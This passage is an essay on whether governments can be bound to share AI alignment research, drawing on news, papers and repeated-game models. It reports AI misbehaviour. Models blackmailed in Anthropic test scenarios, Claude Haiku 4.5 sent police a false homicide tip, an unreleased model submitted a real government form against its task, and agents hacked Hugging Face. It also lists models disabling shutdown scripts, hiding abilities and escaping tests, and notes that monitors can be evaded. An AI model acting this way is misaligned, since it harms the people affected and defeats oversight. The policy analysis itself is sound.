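# Can governments be bound to share AI alignment research?

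## Alignment research, the ways governments could share it, and what binding them means

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and on detecting when they do not. It is part of AI safety, which also covers other dangers, such as criminals misusing a system that works as its makers intended. A poorly aligned system built in one country can do harm in another, so some researchers and officials want governments to share what they learn about alignment. Some would make sharing an obligation, but it is unclear whether an obligation could bind governments that have their own AI programmes, secrecy laws and rivals they do not trust.

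Alignment research often begins with a test. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, placed leading AI models in invented scenarios and found them taking harmful actions in cases that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Its researchers then looked for a cause and, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, came to believe that the blackmail stemmed from internet text in the training data that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. The company says newer models no longer behave this way. Another developer could use every stage of this work by running the scenarios on its own models, looking for the same kind of text in its own training data, and copying the fix.

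Governments had a direct reason to care about alignment research by October 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local agencies. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes an automated test in July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. In another test, described in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an unreleased model was asked to complete a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to open or closed by accident, the model submitted the real form on the agency's website. Anthropic judged the practical impact minimal.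 The agencies had depended on the developer to find and disclose the problem, and the police objected most to the two-month delay in telling them. On the day of the disclosure, the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

### Developer, funder and gatekeeper

A government can develop AI, either by building systems itself or by directing a company that builds them, and it then holds its own alignment results and a record of its own failures. It can also fund alignment research at universities, institutes or firms. And it can act as a gatekeeper, with the power to classify results, license exports and decide which foreigners may work on what. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how this last power affects everyday research. Academics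 who work with colleagues in a rival country may have to check them against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, the American register of goods and software under export control.

These roles can conflict, sometimes within one ministry. The US Department of Commerce contains NIST, the national measurement agency, whose AI centre, CAISI, works with foreign institutes to compare testing methods. NIST (2026) describes this work as a search for good measurement science, but also says the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in doing it. In November 2026 the same department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

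Gatekeeping can also apply to ideas. That month the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The "sensitive technology" they mean to guard includes "knowledge" as well as goods and software, according to the wording quoted in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Nothing suggests that the drafters had alignment methods in mind, but a cautious official could read "knowledge" to include them. If a sharing arrangement covers only a government's role as a funder, for example by requiring open publication of grant-funded work, the government would remain free to classify whatever its own laboratories find.

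### Four forms of sharing

Proposals for sharing differ in how much governments would have to do together. Bucknall and colleagues use *coordination* for parties that acknowledge a shared view or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and *collaboration* for parties that pursue a shared goal jointly. They treat both as kinds of cooperation and concede that scholars do not agree on these terms. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent without undertaking any joint effort. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise. The difference matters for keeping promises because a partner in joint work will probably notice when the other side stops contributing, while parallel work can lapse without anyone outside knowing.

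The existing arrangement is mostly a network of national institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources traces it to a statement of intent that governments released at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and, as the UK government announced, recommitted themselves to the science of measurement and evaluation. This work covers the test in the blackmail example better than the repair. Pairs of members sometimes go further. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises shared information on the risks of frontier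 AI, meaning the most capable systems, but commits the two governments only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

A joint laboratory would be full collaboration. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would have its own computing power and engineers, recruit leading researchers from around the world, and get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that make them. It would publish its safety findings openly. Members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join. Ho and colleagues expect risk-conscious actors such as the American and British governments to start the project, and want membership to widen later.

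An earlier plan, for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, would involve a smaller group of countries. In *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues propose placing it at an American university, with the US National Science Foundation as its main sponsor and "like-minded" allies sharing the cost and the control. It would study AI in general, with alignment at most a part of its work. Either laboratory would probably not control the most capable models and would have to rely on companies for information about them, a difficulty that Chatham House, the London policy institute, raises about such schemes.

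In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose countries are rivals, set up a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems. Sharing testing methods would count as sharing alignment research, at least where the tests look for systems that depart from what people intend. The incident channel would carry reports of failures, which are useful but are not alignment research.

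Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Similarly, in 2025 two competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, ran alignment tests on each other's models, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other could complete its tests. Each accessed the other's models through the interface that paying developers use, so neither had to hand over the models themselves.

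The remaining form is a duty to publish, set out most fully in *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Under its proposal, states would put alignment code and training procedures in public repositories, along with test suites that anyone can run and the results of deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave. Outsiders would have to reproduce the results before a system went into use. An independent authority similar to NIST would decide what counts as an alignment method, and developers would have to disclose alignment failures. This is closer to what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, since each government could publish on its own without a shared building or budget.

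### The argument for publishing

The essay starts from a forecast that states are taking over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as broad as human ability. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It also cites deals in which Anthropic and Meta gave American defence and intelligence agencies access to their models. The forecast had come partly true by late 2026, when the White House had a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI development and safety but companies were still building the models. The argument requires only that governments have enough control over development to keep the results secret, not that they take it over fully. Rules that apply only to private laboratories would not cover work done by military or intelligence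 agencies.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that alignment methods give a country no edge over its rivals, because they help it keep control of its own systems but do not help it train bigger ones.

The essay then imagines that the United States invents a better way to detect deceptive outputs. If the government classifies the method, it gains a temporary advantage in safety, but its adversaries keep using worse methods and one of them is as likely as before to lose control of a system. If the government publishes the method, it keeps its lead in capability, its adversaries' systems become safer, the risk to everyone falls, and public trust rises. The essay describes this as trading one second of lead time for ten minutes on the doomsday clock, and concludes that states should publish even in the middle of a race.

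With that slogan, the essay concedes a strategic loss, though it says elsewhere that publishing involves none. It also says that some methods improve capability along with alignment, that governments could try to remove the sensitive details, and that they should accept a small loss where this fails. The size of the loss depends on capability spillover, the extent to which a safety method also makes a system more powerful or useful. The essay quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on the possibility that a small lead in AI grows over time. It uses the quote to show why races are dangerous, but if leads compound, giving up a second early may also set a government back by much more than a second. And publication makes an adversary safer only if the adversary then uses the method, which takes effort and perhaps some delay.

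According to the essay, state agencies would not agree to any of this "voluntarily." It argues that agencies do not volunteer for audits either, and that the United States has a freedom of information law, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside government departments) and congressional oversight because openness needs a mandate. This fits a little awkwardly with the claim that publishing is free, since an agency should not mind publishing if it loses nothing by doing so. The most likely explanation is that publishing may do the country little harm but still expose the agency to embarrassment or to questions about its budget.

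If publishing alignment research doesn't reduce a country's lead, its legislature could require much of the sharing through domestic law, without a treaty. If publishing does give up some of that lead, each government has a reason to wait for the others, and a domestic mandate becomes hard to pass. A mandate also requires a legislature or court that can give orders to security agencies. For adversaries, the essay instead proposes international inspection, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of nuclear material.

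The essay's last step is to ask whether democratic institutions can act before national security exemptions, which free military and intelligence work from ordinary rules, become entrenched. It calls for the norms to be in place before state programmes grow too strong to constrain. Its evidence is the Manhattan Project and the US National Security Agency surveillance that the public learned of only through leaks. Both are good examples of secret programmes that escaped oversight, but neither shows whether a rule made earlier would have survived.

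### When an arrangement binds

An arrangement binds a government to the extent that it changes what the government would otherwise have done. Take a government that would publish seven of its ten alignment methods without any agreement. A treaty that requires seven doesn't bind it, even though it complies. A treaty that requires all ten doesn't bind it either if it breaches the treaty and still publishes seven. But if it joins a loose pledge with no legal force and publishes nine because its partners are watching, the pledge has bound it, since it published two more methods than it otherwise would have.

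Whether an agreement is legally binding is therefore a separate question from whether it changes what governments do. A treaty creates a legal duty but may not change conduct, and a nonbinding declaration may still change it. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international AI bodies, says informal norms are harder to enforce than law but "can still carry force and see take-up". It also notes that American policy has drifted away from treaties and towards nonbinding agreements. Trump went to the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 opposed to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), so counting only treaties would miss most of what Washington is likely to agree to for now.

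Signatures are weak evidence too, because governments choose what they sign. In the Paris declaration on AI safety and security of November 2026, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies agreed, among other things, to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the United States nor China signed, and that nobody has yet explained how the commitments will be enforced. The disclosure commitment may be a burden for the companies, but most of the six governments have few frontier models to disclose anything about, so it is hard to tell what they would have done differently without it.

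The same doubt applies to the main result of the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and Bessent said that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. That may be why they could agree on it. The promise doesn't change either military's plans unless one of them had meant to launch a major operation with no human involved.

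The incident channel will be easier to judge, since an observer could in principle point to a warning that passes through it. Both governments confirmed the plan in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, VOA reported that the emergency mechanism the two sides had been discussing was not yet operational and that they still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

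## Which alignment research a government can afford to share

An AI incident report reveals little about how a country builds its systems, but a method for training or testing them may reveal more. The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* nevertheless argues that publishing alignment methods has no downside, because they "don't help you win wars or build better products".

Alignment research is less likely to help a government build more powerful AI than to help it use AI. A method that stops a model from deceiving its users probably won't help anyone train a bigger model. But an army that can't predict what an autonomous system will do has to keep it away from anything important, and a method that made the system reliable would let the army use it there. Bucknall and colleagues similarly warn that advances in safety could make a system more suitable for deployment. A government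 could therefore agree that alignment methods don't help to train bigger models and still treat a good method as a military asset.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks to a government of working on AI safety with a rival. The joint work could advance the world frontier of what AI can do, which would displease a government that had hoped to benefit alone. It could help the rival catch up, through the results themselves or through the knowledge and equipment that the partners share. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, researchers who want to estimate what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. And it could give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides use.

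They rate four areas of research against each risk, and none of the ratings is higher than moderate:

| Research area | Advances the world frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a partner openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
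| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, for example that a developer trained a certain model on a certain dataset. This research is relatively safe to share because the checkers only confirm or refute what the other side has already said, and the two sides can agree beforehand on what the instruments may record. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will still see its security systems, and a partner who helps design a checking device could build in a flaw and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would reduce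 the second risk by developing the devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or the steps a developer should take when a model crosses a danger threshold. They get the lowest rating on every risk because they mostly record what all the parties already know. For the same reason, a promise to share them may change very little. Countries can also draft protocols to gain an advantage over rivals. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception, but they describe how Chinese actors promoted telecommunications standards that suited them at an international body. Under world trade rules, countries are supposed to prefer international standards to domestic ones, so China could justify enforcing these standards on foreign companies.

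The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and they leave out much of the research that governments would publish under the essay's proposal. They don't cover methods for training a model to behave well, or interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model. Low ratings for verification and protocols are therefore a poor guide to the risk of publishing a new training method.

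Researchers in rival countries already share a lot without any agreement between their governments. American and Chinese researchers wrote over 46,000 papers together across all of AI in a decade, more than researchers from any other two countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Bucknall and colleagues report that in AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since it overtook Britain in 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

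China also has more to offer than it once did. The *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language safety papers under a broad definition. It lists 11,829 with an American author from 2019 to 2024 and 6,772 with a Chinese one, but Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. Chinese companies are more guarded than researchers who publish papers. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release in the past year. A sharing arrangement would add most if it covered work that governments and companies now withhold.

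### How the cost differs from method to method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of capability spillover. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method to get AI to do what people intend when nobody can write the goal as a formula. It also helped turn models that only continued a text into assistants that answer questions, such as ChatGPT. Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as a technique that improved both safety and performance, and the essay concedes this.

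If one government had invented RLHF in secret and then published it, it would have helped every rival build a better product, and rivals would have been eager to use it. When an alignment method also improves products, a government gives up more of its advantage by sharing it, but the rivals it is meant to make safer are more likely to adopt it. The essay's argument depends on methods that a government can publish without losing any advantage and that adversaries will still adopt. There may be fewer of these than the essay assumes.

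*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* lists interpretability tools among the methods with minimal spillover, along with evaluation benchmarks, monitoring systems and the results of deliberate attacks on models. This seems right for tools that only observe a model. A detector that flags internal activity typical of lying doesn't make the model more capable. But a developer who can see why a model fails at a task may also be able to fix it, and this becomes more likely as the tools improve. The essay includes no measurements to support its ranking of methods by spillover.

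Tests for weapons knowledge add little to what a model can do, but writing the questions and marking the answers requires sensitive knowledge. To find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon, the tester needs to know a fair amount about making one. This is why Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk of evaluations exposing sensitive information as moderate. A hostile developer can also use a good set of tests to measure progress towards the dangerous ability.

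Testers must also get the best performance out of a model, since a test that underrates the danger is worse than no test, and their techniques for doing so can be valuable in themselves. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built this into their reasoning models' standing instructions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

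Governments may not have much of the most useful evidence to share yet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how much more a determined user can do with a model than with search engines, public documents and ordinary software. Its review of the field found few experiments that do this for harmful tasks. Meanwhile, governments can share testing tools without sharing the test questions. The network of national institutes has run a pilot exercise on software that Britain and Singapore built, and early trials suggest that outsiders can run a test in a secure environment without seeing the test data.

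Monitoring methods look less risky to share. A monitor is software that watches an AI agent and flags or blocks actions it shouldn't take. Because it sits outside the model, it doesn't add to the model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues class it as infrastructure, but they think joint work on evaluating monitors avoids the main risks of evaluating models directly, including the risk of advancing a rival's capabilities. Sharing still carries two risks. An attacker who knows what a monitor checks for can try to evade it, so a government would want to publish the method and keep its own settings private. A good monitor also makes it safer to put agents to work, which brings back the problem of the army and its unreliable system.

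### What measurements exist

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI can apply human rights to people's lives, scored 15 models on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Within Google's Gemini family, gains of about 0.6 points in capability came with gains of 0.11 points or less in avoiding harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that, among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero, at −0.14 on tests of misalignment and +0.26 on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules.

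These results show that a more capable model isn't automatically a safer one. But a government deciding what to publish needs to know whether making a model safer also makes it more capable. Neither study ran the direct test, which is to apply a safety method to one model and compare its performance on ordinary tasks before and after.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* gives the essay some indirect support. Models with similar scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning differed in safety depending on who built them. After an adjustment for capability, the developer's effect was 0.34 on misalignment and 0.57 on jailbreaks, on a scale where 1 would mean that the developer explained all the remaining variation. We would expect this if some developers had safety know-how separate from general skill at building models, but it could also mean that some cared more about safety or let their models refuse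 more readily. Half of the 22 models in the jailbreak comparison refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Some safety methods make a system less useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that ways of keeping hazardous abilities out of a model are "not always reliable or competitive". A government could publish such a method without helping a rival catch up, but a rival in a race would have little reason to use it.

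### Removing the sensitive parts

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* suggests that a government could redact methods that improve both safety and capability. How well this would work depends on how easily the parts worth sharing can be separated from the sensitive ones. With RLHF, a developer uses the same procedure to make a model polite, useful or harmless, and only the human judgements differ. Today a government could publish its judgements about harmful answers and lose very little, because every serious developer already has the procedure. When RLHF was new, the procedure was both the valuable part and the sensitive part, so a redacted version would have been of little use to anybody.

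According to the essay, redaction sacrifices some reproducibility. This is a serious concession because the same proposal relies on outsiders to check the results. Outsiders can't reproduce a result if the description omits essential steps, and they may not be able to tell whether a redaction is honest. An agency that wanted to hide a failure could claim that the details would help an adversary.

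A more promising approach is to write a common standard and let each country apply it in private. Bucknall and colleagues point out that countries have worked together on encryption standards while keeping their own secure systems to themselves, and suggest something similar for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A shared standard for testing whether models deceive their users could work the same way. A rival would learn from it what to look for, but not how another country had fixed the problem.

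### Obedience to a repressive government

A method that makes AI do what people intend can also make it do what a dictator intends. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* explains why this might matter more for AI than for earlier technologies. Dictators have needed workers to produce wealth, enforcers who have families and moral limits of their own, and trustworthy people to watch everyone else. AI could do all three jobs. The essay gives this as a reason for openness about state programmes, but it can also be a reason not to publish alignment research. A regime can't replace its police with machines it doesn't trust, so unreliable AI limits its power for now, and better alignment methods would loosen that limit.

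Chinese policy shows how closely the two kinds of alignment can be linked. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework warns that poor training data can disturb the alignment of a model's values and even lead the model to produce illegal information, which in China includes a good deal of political speech. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about chatbots saying the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square than about AI threatening humanity's existence.

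The usual reply is that any state's loss of control over its AI endangers the others, whatever kind of government it has. Recent incidents make this less hypothetical. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. If a Chinese ministry lost control of its agents, they could reach American computers in the same way. TC260's framework lists the same dangers, including models that disable their own shutdown scripts, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test into real systems. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, notes in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the framework is only guidance, while China's binding rules concentrate on services offered to the public and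 on their content.

The reply is more convincing for some methods than for others. A test that shows an agent is about to escape protects people in every country, while a training method that makes an agent follow orders more faithfully mainly helps whoever gives the orders. The greater danger is in autonomous policing and weapons, where repressive governments still lack reliable systems. Censorship is a smaller worry, since Chinese regulators already make companies test most new public models before release and don't need foreign research for that. Even a test for deception would help a repressive government find the systems that might disobey it, so a publisher can reduce this risk by choosing what to release but can't remove it. Secrecy carries a similar danger at home, because an elected government would also face fewer checks if it had obedient AI that nobody outside could examine.

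### What Washington and Beijing say they would share

The American position is unsettled. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, along with ways of keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such exchanges would cover testing and oversight but not training methods. Two months earlier, David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, had been much less willing to cooperate, saying of any Chinese commitment on AI, "We don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers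 few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start.

American officials also worry about access to the models. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's. China called the accusation groundless. If a Chinese laboratory asked for the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other, it would be asking for the kind of access that US officials think Chinese companies abuse. Sharing a method that a partner can run on its own models avoids this problem.

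Beijing sounds more open. Its foreign ministry has said that "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). TC260 calls for closer cross-border exchange and for countries to align their rules and technical standards, with a prominent role for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, adds in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that the framework supports sharing information about risks and cooperating on evaluation methods.

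China has coupled this offer with complaints. According to The Korea Times, Xi said in July that AI must always stay under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. TC260 lists export controls by "certain countries" among AI's safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese negotiator could therefore describe access to American chips as a safety measure, which Washington would be very unlikely to accept.

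Several Chinese companies release model weights for anyone to download, and a country that allows this has little capability left to protect by keeping its alignment methods secret. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, so they have more to lose by sharing alignment methods. This difference may narrow, since Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models.

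Both governments have named evaluation methods as something to exchange, although Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier to work on together than verification. Verification tools are immature, especially for checking how a rival uses its computing power, and Sacks treats the lack of verification as a reason to agree to nothing. But research on these tools is among the safer kinds of work that rivals could do together. While they still had missiles pointed at each other, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment.

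## When keeping a promise to share pays, and how a breach would be found

If a government promised to share its alignment research and then kept the best of it secret, no court could make it hand the results over. Its partners know this, so they may turn down an exchange that would have left everyone better off. This is a commitment problem, because the government benefits from making the promise today but will later benefit from breaking it. Governments can sometimes get around it with a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because breaking it would do that party more harm than good.

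### The promise as a repeated game

Suppose two governments decide in every round whether to share their new alignment results or withhold them. Each gets a payoff of R if both share and P if both withhold. A government that withholds while the other shares gets T, because it learns its rival's methods without revealing its own. Assume T > R > P. If there were only one round, a government that expected its partner to share would do better by withholding.

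Over many rounds, a government that cheats can lose its partner. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with this one. Suppose that a breach goes unnoticed for L rounds, and that both sides then withhold for good. A government that keeps its promise gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A government that cheats gets T for L rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth

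T(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ) + δ^L · P / (1 − δ)

Keeping the promise pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^L(T − P), and rearranging gives

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The left side is the weight the government puts today on the round in which its punishment begins. The right side compares its gain from each round of cheating with its loss in each round once its partner finds out.

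If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the partner notices a breach after one round, the promise holds when δ is at least 0.5. If the partner takes four rounds to notice, δ^4 must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84.

A government may put little weight on the next round because it is impatient, or because the race could be over by then. The race could end, for example, if one country gained such a large advantage that it no longer cared whether its rival shared anything. Let h be the chance per round that the race ends, and suppose the government would otherwise value the next round at 95% of this one. Then the weight it puts on the next round is δ = 0.95(1 − h).

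| Chance per round that the race ends (h) | Weight on the next round (δ) | Breach found after 1 round | Breach found after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.855 | Promise holds | Promise holds |
| 0.3 | 0.665 | Promise holds | Promise fails |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | Promise fails | Promise fails |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured T, R or P for a real alignment method. But the pattern doesn't depend on them. Slow detection and a race near its end both weaken the incentive to keep a promise, and each weakens it more when the other is present.

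The game is also harsher than most diplomacy, because sharing never resumes after a breach. Even a false alarm would end the agreement. Governments could instead suspend sharing for a few rounds, which would limit the damage from mistakes but deter cheating less.

### When little binding is needed

If a government loses nothing by sharing, T is no greater than R. The right side of the condition is then zero or negative, and the promise holds however impatient the governments are and however slowly they detect a breach. The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* assumes this situation. Governments would then need little binding, although each might still want some assurance that the other would share too.

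*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about a treaty against building superintelligence. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that the others were not building it. Such a treaty would therefore need little enforcement. But the argument holds only if leaders on all sides see the danger in the same way, and a government that expects to control the technology may not.

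If sharing alignment research weakens a government's position in the AI race, governments will be hardest to bind to a sharing agreement near the end of the race, which is probably also when good alignment methods matter most. The size of the disadvantage depends largely on how much the shared research also helps rivals build more capable AI. How soon the race might end depends on AI timelines.

The condition also leaves out whether the threat of punishment is believable. The punishment for a breach is that the other side stops sharing. Suppose the United States catches China withholding a method and responds by withholding its own methods. Chinese systems would then be less safe, which would endanger Americans too. Chinese planners could reasonably guess that Washington would keep publishing no matter what China did. The more a government benefits from its rival's safety, the harder it is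 to believe that it would retaliate this way. Such a government would do better to threaten to withhold something else, such as commercial technology.

### Sharing as payment for leaving the race

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which one state shares technology with another in return for a concession. Two states compete to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, and one of them is ahead. In each period, both choose whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has the same probability of being the breakthrough, so neither state knows when the race will end. Discoveries also bring ordinary benefits, which only the leader enjoys until the laggard gets the same knowledge.

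Without an agreement, both states keep doing research until one wins or the laggard falls too far behind and drops out. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it keeps the new one and hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to hand over a discovery, or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends permanently and the race resumes.

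If the laggard stops racing in exchange for the leader's technology, the leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, while the laggard gets technology without paying for research. It is less clear why the leader would keep its promise. If it paid the laggard in money, its lead would grow until the laggard could no longer race effectively, and it could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and might refuse the deal. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology works where money fails mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. In some other cases, only money works.

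The bargain also depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a lead of three, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries because the laggard isn't much of a threat. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when discoveries are frequent, their ordinary benefits are moderate, each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough, and the stakes are high. High stakes help because a leader with much to lose will share with even a fairly distant laggard. When they cut the harm from losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the bargain failed at every gap.

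If ordinary benefits are small enough, a state that is far behind either gives up or accepts a deal. If those benefits are very large, both states race, whatever the gap between them.

Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side can hide what it is doing. In one version, the laggard's research stays secret unless it openly uses what it learns or causes an accident. The bargain can still hold if the breakthrough is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or severe. In another version, the laggard can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader promises to hand one over at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a leader that has been unlucky and has nothing new to hand over looks exactly like one that is cheating, so the deal may collapse even though no one cheated.

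A fixed schedule could be useful for alignment research too. Partners can easily check whether a government has delivered the two methods a year it owes them, but not whether it has delivered everything it found. But the government would presumably pick the two it valued least.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union added the promise of technology after other countries objected to their draft. Some historians doubt that the treaty was a trade, and some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue weapons. The case therefore supports the model only moderately.

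Alignment research may not work as the leader's offer in such a bargain. A method with no commercial or military use wouldn't persuade a laggard to give up much, so the leader would have to offer methods like RLHF, which it would be least willing to publish without getting something in return.

It also requires the laggard to leave the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, but that falls far short of a promise to stop. Nobody knows whether the present gap is the right size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone, but the model measures the gap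 in discoveries, and there is no way to convert months into discoveries.

### What an inspector could see

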